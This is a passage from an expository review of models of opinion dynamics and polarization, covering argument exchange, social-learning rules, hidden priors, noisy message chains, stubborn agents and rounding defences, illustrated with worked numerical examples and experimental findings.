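In each row, the lower group is the mirror image of the upper one. With a bias of 0.5, the outcome also depends on where the groups begin. Groups that start at 0.6 and 0.4 move apart to 0.87 and 0.13, but groups that start at 0.95 and 0.05 move closer together, to the same two values.

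Segregation without bias never polarizes opinions, but greater segregation reduces the bias needed to prevent agreement, from 0.8 when h is 0.6 to 0.1 when h is 0.95.

The word "bias" is a little unfair to the case b = 1. With w = 0, the rule multiplies the old odds by s/(1 − s), which is Bayes' rule for someone who treats what they hear as new evidence of that strength. The mistake is doing this every round, when the group is mostly repeating itself. Persuasion bias was the same mistake, but in that model it led to consensus because people averaged estimates instead of adding up evidence.

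No one has measured b, and Dandekar and colleagues leave testing the rule on people to others. The 1979 finding is about how people treat evidence, but the formula assumes they treat bare opinions the same way, which is a much bolder claim. With b = 1 and w = 0, it implies that two people at 0.6 and 0.7 who tell each other only those numbers will both move to 0.78.

### Trading arguments

Mäs and Flache's own model explains why like-minded people might go beyond what any of them thought at the start. A person's opinion is the balance of the arguments they currently have in mind,

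opinion = (arguments for − arguments against) / (all arguments in mind),

which runs from −1 to 1. In a conversation, one person picks up a random argument from the other and forgets the one that has gone longest without mention. Suppose Eva and Finn each have four arguments for a tax and two against, so both are at 0.33. Averaging would leave them there. But there is a two-in-three chance that the argument Finn passes on is in favour. If Eva hasn't heard it, and it replaces one of her arguments against, she has five for and one against and moves to 0.67. Finn has pulled her past his own position.

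People in the model are also more likely to talk to someone whose opinion is similar to their own. Mäs and Flache give this preference a strength, with 0 meaning that people pick partners at random. In one run with a strength of 9, a hundred simulated people each started with five arguments for and five against, drawn at random from thirty on each side, so everyone was exactly neutral. After 30,000 conversations, nearly all were at −1 or 1, in two camps of about equal size. Models based on averaging, anchors at the same value or distance-based repulsion all predict that a population that starts in complete agreement stays that way.

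Groups split only when people strongly prefer to talk to others who share their views. In simulations with 20 people, all 500 runs at each strength below 3 ended in consensus, and at a strength of 3 one run ended in a split. Splits became more common as the strength rose further. With a weaker preference, somebody in one camp sooner or later talks to an opponent, learns an argument for the other side, and spreads it among friends.

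Mäs and Flache tested the mechanism with 96 participants in groups of eight. Each group had to decide where to build a leisure centre on a line between two towns, from −50 to 50. Everyone got three arguments, two of which favoured town A for half the group and town B for the other half. Nobody knew there were two types. The computer paired people with others of the same type for three rounds, then with the opposite type for four. Some groups exchanged only opinions, some only arguments, and some both. The figures show how much an index of division changed per round.

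| What people exchanged | Three rounds with the same type | Four rounds with the other type |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions only | −0.21 (not distinguishable from zero) | −1.01 |
| Arguments only | +1.71 | −2.75 |
| Both | +1.91 | −2.74 |

Like-minded people became more extreme only when they could exchange reasons. The argument model predicts this, and it is evidence against applying the biased-assimilation formula to opinions stated without reasons. When opposites met, they converged in all three versions, whereas distance-based repulsion predicts that they would move further apart. Meeting opposites also reduced polarization by more than meeting like-minded people had increased it. In the groups that exchanged only arguments, the index rose by about 5 over the first three rounds and fell by 11 over the last four.

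The design did favour hardening in the early rounds. All the people leaning towards town A held the same argument for town B, so they could never learn a new one from each other. Mäs and Flache also dropped 6 of their 18 sessions because too many participants had leaned the wrong way at the start, which left only four sessions for each version. Because the computer chose the partners, the experiment did not test whether people seek out similar company as strongly as the model needs. Mäs and Flache doubt that Americans seek it strongly enough for the model alone to explain their growing divide. They suggest that people may also disregard arguments against their side, in which case biased assimilation and argument exchange would reinforce each other.

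The essay experiment on redistribution fits this picture, since some of its readers hardened after reading a writer on their own side.

### Politics outside the laboratory

The best-known evidence for a backfire comes from Bail and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They surveyed more than a thousand American Republicans and Democrats who used Twitter often, then paid a random part of each group to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians and opinion leaders on the other side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became substantially more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative one became slightly more liberal, though that change could be due to chance.

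The Twitter result conflicts with the laboratory results, where people moved towards opposing views. The laboratory messages came from anonymous strangers, while the Twitter messages came from prominent partisans whom followers would have recognised as the other side, the situation that signed networks describe. But repulsion isn't the only possible explanation. A Republican who reads a month of liberal messages may think of objections to each one, or look for them, and end up with more conservative arguments than before.

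Backfire also isn't a regular result. Another study, *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects*, found little of it. Reviews of the wider literature differ. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines* concludes that contact with opponents tends to moderate people offline but doesn't seem to do so online. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* discusses the Twitter experiment alongside a two-month Facebook experiment, in which news from the other side's outlets made people less hostile to opponents.

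The evidence on like-minded company is more consistent. Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2024), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, recruited party supporters from across the United Kingdom and randomly assigned them to discuss a policy issue either with people from their own side or in a mixed group. Afterwards the like-minded groups were more polarized than the mixed ones, both in their policy views and in their feelings about the other side. This difference could arise because views harden in like-minded groups, soften in mixed ones, or both, and Mäs and Flache's experiment suggests that both happen. The comparison also doesn't show that arguments caused the difference, since members of a like-minded group may feel pressure to sound loyal.

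Argument exchange therefore has the best experimental support of the three mechanisms. It correctly predicts that like-minded people become more extreme when they give reasons but not when they only state positions, and that opponents who talk converge. Biased assimilation is a plausible account of how people interpret evidence, but its formula is untested and predicts poorly when people exchange only numbers. There is little evidence for repulsion by distance alone. Repulsion by identity remains possible, and the main evidence for it comes from the Republicans on Twitter.

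### Opinions and dislike

Two camps can grow more hostile to each other without moving further apart on any issue. Political scientists call this hostility *affective polarization*. The Facebook and Twitter experiments seem to contradict each other partly because the first measured dislike and the second measured opinions on policy. News from the other side could make people less hostile without changing their policy views, or even while hardening them.

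Takács and colleagues measured both liking and opinion change in the same people, and found that disagreement reduced liking but dislike did not push opinions further apart. In the rounds of their second experiment where they did not try to create dislike, liking fell by about 3 points for every 10 points of disagreement. The fitted equations predict that a participant would give a partner 80 points away a liking score of about 45, just below neutral, and still move about 16 points closer to that partner.

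In a signed network, by contrast, hostile ties come first and opinions follow from them. To include hostility, a modeller can give each person two numbers, one for their opinion and one for their feeling about the other camp, and estimate separately how each responds to contact. Dislike could still affect opinions indirectly, because people who dislike the other camp probably talk to it less and so hear more of their own side's arguments. Hostility would then deepen the division even if nobody ever moved away from an opponent's view, and the remedy would be to keep the two sides talking, whereas a model with repulsion implies that they should talk less.

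## Checking whether differences in information or priors explain the disagreement

People who want only to get a fact right can disagree for years because they have different evidence, start from different priors or read the same evidence differently. Some of them do so while following Bayes' rule exactly. Aumann's theorem rules this out only for people who share a prior and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. A long disagreement therefore doesn't prove that anyone is hostile, stubborn or committed to different values. A researcher can often tell these explanations apart, because they imply different things about what would change people's minds.

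### New evidence, then averaging

Under plain averaging, people get all their information at the start. Jadbabaie, Molavi and colleagues (2012), in *Non-Bayesian social learning*, let evidence keep arriving. In each round a person sees a private signal, updates on it by Bayes' rule, and averages the result with the beliefs that their neighbours held in the previous round:

new belief = own weight × own Bayesian update + sum of (weight × neighbour's previous belief).

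The weights add up to 1. The person then uses this average as the prior for the next signal, without considering where the average came from.

Suppose Ada watches one flip of the coin every day and Ben sees none. Both start at 0.5 and give each other half the weight. The coin lands heads, heads, tails.

| Day | Flip | Ada after Bayes' rule | Ada after averaging | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
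| 2 | Heads | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 3 | Tails | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

Someone who applied Bayes' rule to all three flips would have a belief of 0.7. Ada's belief is well below that because Ben's, which lags behind hers, keeps pulling it down. Ben's belief is still rising on the third day because of the earlier heads.

In the long run both become certain of the coin's true bias. Suppose it favours heads. From 0.5, Ada's Bayesian step takes her to 0.7 with probability 0.7 and to 0.3 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.58. New evidence therefore raises belief in the truth on average. Averaging with neighbours doesn't change the group's total belief if we weight each person's belief by their long-run influence. So the group's weighted belief in the truth tends to rise, and since it can't go above 1, the rise must eventually stop. It stops only when everyone predicts their own signals correctly.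 Ada can't do that while she still gives some probability to a tails bias, and Ben can't keep believing in a tails bias after she has stopped, because he keeps averaging with her.

Who is influential doesn't affect what the group ends up believing, unlike in plain averaging. Persuasive people with poor information can still mislead everyone at first.

Molavi and Jadbabaie (2011), in *On Non-Bayesian Social Learning*, showed that the result needs only weak conditions. Everyone must be able to reach everyone else through the network and must give some weight to their own evidence. At least one person must start by giving the truth a probability above zero. For every false state, at least one person's signals must be able to distinguish it from the truth, but no one person's signals have to do this for all the false states. No single signal has to be most likely under the truth. In their example,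 a coin lands heads a third of the time, and the rival theories are a quarter and three fifths. Heads is most likely under the three-fifths theory and tails under the one-quarter theory, so neither favours the truth. But the sequence heads, tails, tails has a probability of 0.148 under the truth, against 0.141 and 0.096 under the rivals, and the group sees such sequences repeatedly.

If people follow this rule, a disagreement about a fact can last only if one of the conditions fails. People may have stopped receiving evidence, the evidence may not distinguish between the theories, or somebody may not be listening to others. A person who ignores everyone and sees nothing informative keeps their starting belief forever, and nobody who listens to them ever becomes certain. Even if the conditions hold, people may still disagree because not enough time has passed.

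### What people forget when they average

*A Theory of Non-Bayesian Social Learning* (Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie, 2018) explains why people might use Bayes' rule for their own evidence but average other people's beliefs. It derives this updating rule from assumptions about behaviour. The main assumption is *imperfect recall*, which means that people treat their neighbours' current beliefs as a full summary of what those neighbours know and forget how the beliefs developed. A Bayesian would compare a neighbour's belief today with that neighbour's belief yesterday to work out what the neighbour has just learned, but someone with imperfect recall uses only today's belief.

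Molavi, Tahbaz-Salehi and Jadbabaie add three more assumptions. First, renaming the states makes no difference. Second, if a neighbour's belief in a state goes up, so does the listener's. Third, the relative odds that a person gives to two states depend only on what their neighbours think about those two. Together, these assumptions allow only rules in which people raise each neighbour's odds to the power of that neighbour's weight and multiply the results. This is the logarithmic pooling that Gilardoni and Clayton studied. In an earlier version, *Foundations of non-Bayesian Social Learning* (2015), they point out that Bayesians generally satisfy all three extra assumptions, so this rule departs from Bayes only through forgetting.

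Ordinary averaging departs from Bayesian updating in two ways, because it also breaks the last assumption. Suppose the coin may favour heads, favour tails or be fair. Ada gives these probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and Ben gives them 0.05, 0.1 and 0.85. Ada thinks a heads bias is twice as likely as a tails bias, and Ben thinks the reverse. If they average their probabilities, they get 0.325 for heads and 0.2 for tails, a ratio of about 1.6 to 1. If they learn that the coin isn't fair before they average, the ratio is 1 to 1. Ben's views on the fair coin shouldn't affect how heads compares with tails, and under the odds rule they don't. A researcher can therefore test which rule people use with one question that has three possible answers.

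The two rules also differ when someone is certain. Suppose one member of a group is sure that the coin favours tails, when it actually favours heads. Under averaging, listening to the others raises this person's probability of a heads bias above zero, so everyone can still learn the truth. Under the odds rule, everyone who listens to this person also gives a heads bias zero probability in the next round, and soon nobody can learn that the coin favours heads.

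If nobody starts at zero, both rules lead to the truth as long as people who all agree keep their opinions when they get no new evidence. For the odds rule, this holds if each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose everybody thinks the odds of a heads bias are 3 to 1. If the weights add up to 1.2, ten rounds of talk with no new evidence raise the odds to about 900 to 1. If the weights add up to 0.8, the odds fall to about 1.1 to 1. Molavi and colleagues proved that in the first case the group may become certain of something false, because early signals count for too much, and that in the second it stays unsure forever. Their condition also limits how far a rule may depart from multiplying odds.

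Even a group that is sure to learn the truth may do so slowly. Under the odds rule, each of Ada's flips eventually counts in everyone's belief with a weight equal to her long-run influence. Her flips bring the odds to 100 to 1 after about 14 days if she has all the influence, and after about 136 days if she has a tenth of it. Two camps that share a network but get their evidence from a few people with little influence could therefore disagree for a long time while their beliefs are converging.

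### When nobody knows where the others started

The combined rule allows priors to differ, because a steady stream of evidence makes them irrelevant. When evidence is limited, priors matter, and it also matters whether people know each other's priors. *Public Disagreement* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2012) studies perfect Bayesians who have different priors and repeatedly announce their estimates truthfully until nobody's estimate changes.

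Suppose Ada and Carla estimate the harm from a ton of emissions. Before seeing any evidence, Ada's estimate is 30 dollars and Carla's is 60. Each then reads a private study that she considers as reliable as her prior. The estimate is 60 dollars in Ada's study and 40 in Carla's, so they announce the midpoints, 45 and 50.

If they know each other's priors, Ada can work out that Carla's study said 40, since Carla's estimate of 50 is halfway between 40 and her prior of 60. Carla can do the same for Ada. Each then averages her own prior with both studies, which takes Ada to 43.3 and Carla to 53.3, where their estimates stay. In general, if *n* people have one study each, and each study has τ² times the variance of a prior, a fraction τ²/(n + τ²) of the gap between the priors remains. Here that is a third of 30 dollars.

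The gap between them grew from 5 to 10 dollars because they learned from each other. By chance, their studies had brought them closer together, and once they shared the evidence, only the difference in their priors remained. So a gap that widens after an honest exchange doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly.

Now suppose the priors are hidden, and each believes the other's prior is 45, give or take 10, and unrelated to her own. When Ada hears 50, she can't tell whether Carla read an alarming study or was already alarmed before reading it, so she moves only a little, to 47. Carla moves to 49. Each could have predicted the other's second number from the first two announcements, so they learn nothing from the second round or any later one. Neither ever fully learns what the other's study said, however long they talk.

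Here the gap between Ada and Carla was 2 dollars with hidden priors and 10 with known ones, although they learned less from each other when the priors were hidden. The size of a gap is thus a poor measure of how well people communicate. On average, though, hidden priors leave a larger gap between people whose priors come from different ranges. If Ada's and Carla's priors typically differ by 30 dollars and everybody knows this, the expected gap is 12 dollars when the individual priors are hidden and 10 when they are known.

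People's beliefs about each other's priors can create disagreement even when their actual priors and information are the same. In Sethi and Yildiz's example, restated here in dollars, Ada and Carla both have a prior of $50 and both get an estimate of $50 from their studies, so both announce $50. But Ada believes that people like Carla start at around $60, and Carla believes that people like Ada start at around $40. Ada concludes that Carla's study must have been reassuring and moves down to $48. Carla concludes that Ada's must have been alarming and moves up to $52.

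Large groups are worse at sharing evidence when people don't know each other's priors. Suppose a hundred people together hold as much evidence as one good study. Each person's announcement is then about 99% prior and 1% evidence, and listeners who don't know the priors can't separate the two. If they knew the priors, sharing the evidence would halve their differences. Otherwise, the differences stay almost as large as before anyone spoke. If people know the priors only in their own social group, early conversation makes opinions more uniform within each group and moves the groups apart. In those early rounds, members of the smaller group also tend to be further from the truth, because they can interpret fewer people. If everyone keeps talking, all the evidence eventually becomes known.

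When nobody knows anyone else's prior, evidence stays hidden permanently only if the priors are unrelated. If Ada's prior tells her something about Carla's, then Ada's reaction to Carla's first stated belief reveals what Ada expected Carla's prior to be, and hence Ada's own prior. Sethi and Yildiz prove that, outside some special cases, all the evidence is then revealed and people reach the same beliefs as they would have with known priors. Most people couldn't do this calculation in a conversation, so hidden priors probably block information in practice even when they are related.

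They illustrate lasting public disagreement with surveys about the murder trial of O. J. Simpson. During jury selection, 54% of white and 10% of black respondents thought that Simpson was guilty or probably guilty. After closing arguments the figures were 70% and 12%, and after the verdict they were 63% and 15%. The gap grew from 44 to 58 points during a trial that the whole country could watch. But both groups moved in the same direction over that period, as we would expect if they read the evidence alike and started from different priors. In that case, more white respondents would have started close enough to "probably guilty" for the same evidence to change their answer.

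### Choosing whom to listen to

Hidden priors also affect whose opinion is worth asking for. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, consider people who face a new question in each period and can look up one other person's opinion about it. The sources differ in how much they know, and also in how well the listener understands their perspective. If π is the precision of the source's information and v is the precision with which the listener knows the source's prior, the listener's noise is

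1/π + 1/(π²v).

The first term is the source's own error, and the second comes from not knowing how much of the opinion is prior.

Suppose a specialist has π = 4 but is a stranger (v = 0.1), and a generalist has π = 2 but is an old acquaintance (v = 10). The noise is 0.875 for the specialist and 0.525 for the generalist, so a sensible listener asks the generalist. A listener also learns about a source's perspective from each opinion they hear. If the listener's own information has a precision of 1, two consultations with the specialist would be enough to make the specialist the better source. But the listener never consults the specialist, because the generalist is always the better choice for the question at hand.

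In Sethi and Yildiz's model, expertise varies from question to question, so people listen to a stranger when the stranger is much better informed. If people start with a good enough idea of each other's perspectives, everyone eventually listens to whoever knows most. Otherwise, each person settles on a few familiar experts, and a population of identical people can divide into groups that listen only to their own members, even though nobody dislikes or distrusts anyone. The choice of source doesn't depend on how far the source's prior is from the listener's, so an opponent with a well-known bias can be a better source than an ally whose perspective is less well known. Sethi and Yildiz compare this to election forecasting, where a small poll from a firm with a known lean can be more informative than a large one from a firm whose lean is unknown.

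This lets researchers distinguish people who avoid distant opinions, as in earlier confidence-bound models, from people who avoid strangers because they can't interpret them. The model assumes that people always choose the best source for the current question and never make an effort to get to know someone, so it exaggerates how stuck they become with familiar sources.

### When people doubt what the evidence means

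With known priors, more evidence brings people's beliefs closer together. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that beliefs can fail to converge if people are even slightly unsure how the evidence relates to the truth.

Suppose Ada and Dev read daily reports of coin flips. Ada is almost sure that 70% of the reports will say heads if the coin favours heads, and 30% if it favours tails. Dev is almost sure that the figures are 80% and 20%. Over thousands of reports, the share saying heads settles at 70%. Ada becomes practically certain that the coin favours heads. Dev realises that his assumptions were wrong somewhere. Either the coin favours heads and the share is 10 points from his figure, or it favours tails and the share is 50 points away. If he thinks a 50-point miss is a fifth as likely as a 10-point one, he puts the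 odds that the coin favours heads at 5 to 1, a probability of 0.83, and further reports will not change his estimate.

The result would be the same if Dev had initially thought the chance of any miss was one in a million. He now knows that a miss happened, so only the relative likelihood of the two misses matters, and even a tiny initial doubt can leave substantial disagreement. Before the reports arrived, each expected to learn the truth and expected the other not to. They would forecast the same share of heads in next week's reports, so comparing those forecasts can't settle the argument, but watching the coin directly would.

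The size of the gap depends on the relative probabilities Dev gives to unlikely explanations. If he thought large misses were much rarer than small ones, his belief would be close to Ada's. The result shows that Bayesians can end up disagreeing, but it doesn't show how often real disagreements have this form.

### Messages that change on the way

In the coin example, Ada and Dev held different assumptions about the reports. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, found that people with exactly the same prior can also end up disagreeing, if news reaches them through a chain of others. Their example is whether avocados are good or bad for cholesterol. A source observes a signal and passes it on, and at each step there is some chance that "good" turns into "bad" or the reverse, through a mistake or on purpose. If each kind of error has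 probability μ at every step, and M = 1 − 2μ, the message that arrives after *t* steps matches the truth with probability

X(t) = (1 + Mᵗ)/2.

With 5% errors, M is 0.9. The message is right 95% of the time after one step, 67% after ten and 56% after twenty.

A listener who knows the error rates can still learn the truth from enough independent chains, however long the chains are. The number needed grows in proportion to 1/(pᵗM²ᵗ), where p is the probability that a person passes a message on. With 5% errors, ten more steps multiply the number by about 8 if people pass on everything they hear, and by about 8,400 if they pass on only half.

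This changes if the listener isn't quite sure of the error rates. Suppose they hear from infinitely many chains, which removes chance variation, and the error rates in the two directions add up to 10%. The last column shows the error rates at which bad avocados would produce the same share of "good" messages as good avocados do when the two error rates are equal.

| Steps | Share of "good" messages if avocados are good | Share if they are bad | Rates of "bad" becoming "good" and the reverse that would hide the truth |
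|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 79.5% | 20.5% | None |
| 10 | 67.4% | 32.6% | None |
| 20 | 56.1% | 43.9% | 6.4% and 3.6% |
| 30 | 52.1% | 47.9% | 5.4% and 4.6% |
| 50 | 50.3% | 49.7% | 5.05% and 4.95% |

After thirty steps, a listener who hears "good" 52% of the time must know the error rates to within half a percentage point to learn much. After fifty, they must know them to within a twentieth of a point. Jackson and colleagues prove that with any uncertainty about the ratio of the two error rates, a listener's belief returns to the prior as the chains get longer, no matter how many chains there are. If people prefer to pass on good news, a listener can also learn from how few messages arrive. For example, a researcher who knows that many teams are studying something but hears of few results may guess that most found nothing. But over long chains, this inference also depends on knowing the error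 rates exactly.

People can therefore disagree because they are at different distances from the evidence. A health scientist two steps from the studies learns the truth, while someone thirty steps away stays near their shared prior, though both are Bayesian. Talking to each other doesn't guarantee agreement, because their conversation is noisy too. Knowing how far each message had travelled would help the distant listener, since comparing messages after *t* and *t* + 1 steps shows how a step changes them.

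Most of the model's assumptions make learning easier for the listener. The chains are independent, their length is known, and nobody reasons badly. However, the impossibility result is about long chains, and in the table someone ten steps away can still learn. The theory also explains why many people remain unmoved by settled science better than it explains why two camps are confident of opposite things. Distance leaves people near their priors, so it produces confident opposition only if those priors were already confident and opposed.

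### Polarizing on every issue, and agreeing on the wrong one

Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*, studies how far apart Bayesians can move after seeing the same public evidence. Suppose two Bayesians disagree on a single issue with finitely many possible answers, but agree about how likely the evidence is under each answer. By an earlier theorem, the evidence can't move one of them up and the other down. With two issues, it can move them in opposite directions on both at once.

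Suppose the best economic policy and the best immigration policy are each either liberal or conservative. One person assigns probability 3/8 to liberal on both, 1/8 to conservative on both, and 1/4 to each mixed combination, so liberal has a probability of 5/8 on each issue. The other person swaps the 3/8 and the 1/8. Both then learn that the best policies are either both liberal or both conservative, but not which. This rules out the mixed combinations, so the first person's probability for liberal rises to 3/4 on each issue, and the second person's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. With two issues and two answers each, only this kind of evidence can permanently polarize both people on both issues.

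The account is testable because it limits how Bayesians can diverge. In the example, both people raise their probability that the conservative policy is best on both issues, the first from 1/8 to 1/4 and the second from 3/8 to 3/4. Danenberg proves that in the long run Bayesians can't diverge on all such combinations as well as on the separate issues. A survey that asks about only one issue at a time could therefore make reasonable people look irrational, and questions about combinations would show whether they are. The model treats the best policy as a fact to discover, so it leaves out people who agree about consequences but want different things.

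The paper also cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 67% of Americans attributed partisan disagreement over basic facts mainly to different interpretations of the same information. They may be wrong about the causes, but their view fits these models better than the explanation that people see different news.

Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, extend the odds rule to people who also share their interpretations of the evidence. An interpretation is what a person would expect to see if each hypothesis were true. People pool their beliefs through one network and their interpretations through another. The interpretations converge on a compromise that the most influential interpreters dominate, and everyone becomes certain of whichever hypothesis best fits the data under that shared interpretation.

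In one version of the example, 70% of people have had a vaccine that prevents about 71% of severe disease, so vaccinated people make up 40% of severe cases. One community expects that share to be 30% if the vaccine works and 70% if it doesn't, and correctly concludes that it works. The other expects 5% if it works and 80% if it doesn't. For this second community, each severe case in a vaccinated person counts 16 to 1 against the vaccine, while each case in an unvaccinated person counts less than 5 to 1 in favour, so it concludes that the vaccine has failed. If the first community has 90% of the influence over beliefs and people share only beliefs, everyone comes to the right conclusion. If people also share their interpretations of the data, and the second community has 90% of the influence over those, everyone comes to the wrong one. If the communities swap these influences, sharing only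 beliefs leads everyone to the wrong conclusion, and sharing interpretations as well corrects it.

If everyone starts with an accurate reading of their own data, sharing readings can never help and sometimes hurts, because one shared reading can't fit places where the data differ. Nobody in the model spreads false data, and the group ends up unanimous and confident whether or not sharing has hurt. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the group is right, just as disagreement is weak evidence that people are irrational. The model assumes that people never check their readings against what they see, so the harm is probably smaller where people can notice that a prediction has failed.

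### Observations that separate the explanations

A survey of positions would look much the same under many of these explanations, so a researcher has to intervene and see whose opinions change. The table shows what to expect when the disagreement is factual, and includes a difference in values for comparison.

| Why people disagree | The other side repeats itself | They learn more about the source | Everyone sees all the evidence |
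|---|---|---|---|
| Different evidence, same priors | No effect after the first time | Matters if it shows how much the source has seen | They agree |
| Averaging that hasn't finished | They keep moving closer | Little effect if weights are habits | They agree sooner |
| Hidden priors | No effect after the first time | They listen more once they know the source's lean | The gap shrinks with each study |
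| Doubts about what the evidence means | No effect | A check on reliability can settle it | The gap may last |
| Distorted messages | Little effect | They respond more to news from nearer its origin | They agree if they see the originals |
| Different values | No effect on preferences | No effect on preferences | Estimates converge, preferences don't |

*Repeated statements* distinguish averaging from nearly every other explanation. Suppose Ada is at 0.7 and Ben tells her 0.155 three times. If Ada is Bayesian and shares his prior, she moves to 0.3 the first time and stays there. If she averages with equal weights, she moves to 0.43, then 0.29, then 0.22. Ada must know that Ben has learned nothing between statements, because repeating a number after seeing new evidence is informative. The players in the Indian and Mexican experiments often reacted to neighbours who couldn't have learned anything,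 so repetition probably matters outside the laboratory too. If Ada's and Ben's priors may be related, the second statement can give her new information, so the researcher should look at her response to the third.

*The source of a claim* is most useful when the researcher varies one thing about it. For example, a researcher can tell a random half of the participants that a forecaster's estimates are usually 10 dollars too high. If hidden priors are the obstacle, these participants should subtract the 10 dollars and then give the forecaster more weight than the other half does, even though they have heard something unflattering. If people avoid distant views or outsiders, this information should reduce the forecaster's influence. To look for distortion, a researcher can attribute the same claim either to the scientist who did the study or to a friend of a friend. To look for double counting,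 they can reveal that two friends heard the claim from the same doctor.

*Pooled evidence* should be shared in several rounds. A single round can mislead, since Ada and Carla moved further apart when they exchanged their studies. Over several rounds, people who differ only in their priors should converge at a predictable rate. If each study is as reliable as a prior, a 30-dollar gap falls to 15 dollars after one shared study, 10 after two and 3 after nine. A gap that stops shrinking suggests that people interpret the evidence differently. Asking them beforehand what they would expect to see if each side were right would reveal this, as the answers of 30% and 5% would have done in the vaccine example.

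*Others' stated values* are harder to interpret, because knowing someone's values changes what we can infer about the facts from their position. Suppose Eva thinks the harm, all of it abroad, is 60 dollars, and Finn wants a tax of 20. If she assumes that he shares her values, she takes 20 as his estimate of the harm, and if she gives it equal weight she moves to 40. If he then explains that he counts harm abroad at half, she can infer that his estimate is 40, and she should move only to 50. If Eva only wants information, she therefore moves less toward Finn's number once she knows his values, and changes only her estimate of the harm. If Finn's values influence her own, she may instead keep her estimate and give less weight to foreigners.

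We can't tell which of these is happening by watching whom Eva consults. The supplement to Sethi and Yildiz's 2016 paper includes a variant in which people have the same priors but different, hidden preferences, so Eva might keep asking familiar people because she is uncertain about others' priors or about their preferences. We can find out which by having her answer the separate survey questions about harm, weight and tax both before and after she hears Finn's reasons.

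## Judging whether a collective opinion will last

To judge whether a group's opinion will last, a forecaster needs to know how it responds to disturbances as well as why the group holds it. After a disturbance, the opinion may return to where it was, shift permanently, or split into several. The outcome depends on the model and on the kind of disturbance. Examples include a scandal that changes one person's view for a week, a newspaper that takes the same line for twenty years, random changes in people's moods, and friends who stop speaking to each other. A group that recovers easily from one of these may not recover from another.

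### A one-off shift

Suppose plain averaging has brought A, B and C to agree on a tax of 35 dollars, and some event then pushes B up by 30, to 65. One round later all three are at 50, and they stay there. B has half the long-run influence, so half the push becomes permanent for everyone. They don't return to 35 because averaging leaves a group at whatever number its members share. The three will keep coming back to agreement, but each such event can change the number they agree on.

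People with anchors return to their resting opinions after a temporary shift. With a susceptibility of 0.5, A, B and C rest at 9.2, 27.5 and 75.8. If B's opinion jumps by 30 but no anchor changes, all three are 7.5 above their resting opinions after one round and 3.75 above after two, and the shift eventually disappears. The shift lasts only if an anchor changes. If B's anchor rises by 30, from 20 to 50, the resting opinions of A, B and C rise by 7.5, 22.5 and 7.5. A forecaster who sees B's stated opinion jump should therefore find out whether what B wants has also changed.

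With a confidence bound, the size of the push matters. In the example with a bound of 0.25, three people agreed at 0.13 and two at 0.80. If a push moves one of the three up by 0.15, the other two still listen and the group settles 0.05 higher. If it moves that person up by 0.30, the other two stop listening and stay at 0.13, leaving the person alone at 0.43. A push of 0.45 moves the person to 0.58, close enough to join the pair at 0.80, and those three meet at 0.73.

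Small pushes are therefore more dangerous, because the group settles at a new opinion after each one. After six pushes of 0.15, with time between them to settle, the group is at 0.43. The seventh brings the pushed member within reach of the pair, and all five end up agreeing on 0.60.

Under the biased-assimilation formula, even a tiny push across the tipping point makes someone who would eventually have fully supported a position fully oppose it instead. Beliefs about a fact are less vulnerable to a single shock if evidence keeps arriving, because the new evidence gradually outweighs it.

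### A source that never yields

A *stubborn agent* is someone in a model who influences others but never changes opinion, such as a party, a newspaper or a determined neighbour. Suppose A, B and C agree on 35, and A then moves a tenth of A's total weight from A's own opinion to a broadcaster who always says 100. Even though B and C don't listen to the broadcaster, all three end up at 100, because that is now the only shared opinion that averaging leaves unchanged.

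The weight affects only how fast opinions approach 100. At 10%, the distance halves about every 31 rounds, and at 1% about every 280. If the broadcaster closed down after 31 rounds, the three would settle at about 68.

With anchors, the same broadcaster at 10% raises A, B and C by 6.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and the effect lasts only as long as the broadcasts do. With a confidence bound, a broadcaster at 0.30 draws the group at 0.13 up to 0.30, but one at 0.50 has no effect on it. A campaigner who wants the group to reach 0.50 should therefore start at 0.30 and move up slowly.

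### Rounding as a defence

The result about wise crowds assumes that everybody averages honestly, so one stubborn agent undermines it. *Granular DeGroot Dynamics* (Amir, Arieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes a rule meant to be nearly as simple as averaging while withstanding a manipulator. People round the opinions they hear to the nearest point on a grid, average them, and round the result to the grid again. When a number falls halfway between two grid points, they choose the one closer to their current opinion.

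The grid keeps opinions stable because rounding can cancel a weak influence. Suppose the rule is adapted to A, B and C, who all agree on 40 dollars, and A gives 5% of the weight to the broadcaster, whose opinion is 100. A's average is then 43. If people round to the nearest 10 dollars, A goes back to 40 and nobody's opinion changes. If they round to the nearest dollar, A moves to 43, B and C follow, and the three rise gradually until they stop at 60, 57 and 56. Without rounding, they would reach 100.

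Amir and colleagues proved that if people round their opinions to a suitable grid of values, each manipulator affects only people within a limited number of steps in the network, and everyone further away very probably ends up close to the truth. A finer grid makes those distant people more accurate but widens the area each manipulator affects. In their simulation, 10,000 people on a square lattice start with random opinions between 0 and 1, except for one who always says 0. When people rounded to hundredths, the stubborn person's influence was still confined to a surrounding patch after 100,000 rounds. With plain averaging, that influence had no limit.

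Rounding also protects naive learners from slight mishearing, which under plain averaging could make opinions drift without limit. The first rounding corrects any mishearing smaller than half a grid step. Bayesians, by contrast, lose information when they round the probabilities they exchange.

The guarantee requires the number of people within r steps of anyone to grow much more slowly than exponentially with r, as it does when people are linked only to those who live nearby. In friendship networks that number tends to multiply with each step, so a radius that covers one neighbourhood in a geographic network could cover everyone.

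The rule also offers little protection against a well-placed organised group. On the coarsest grid, where people can hold only 0 or 1, the rule amounts to following the majority of one's contacts. Mossel and Tamuz describe networks of any size in which, under this rule, 18 particular people who share an opinion eventually bring everyone else round to it.

### Sources that contradict each other

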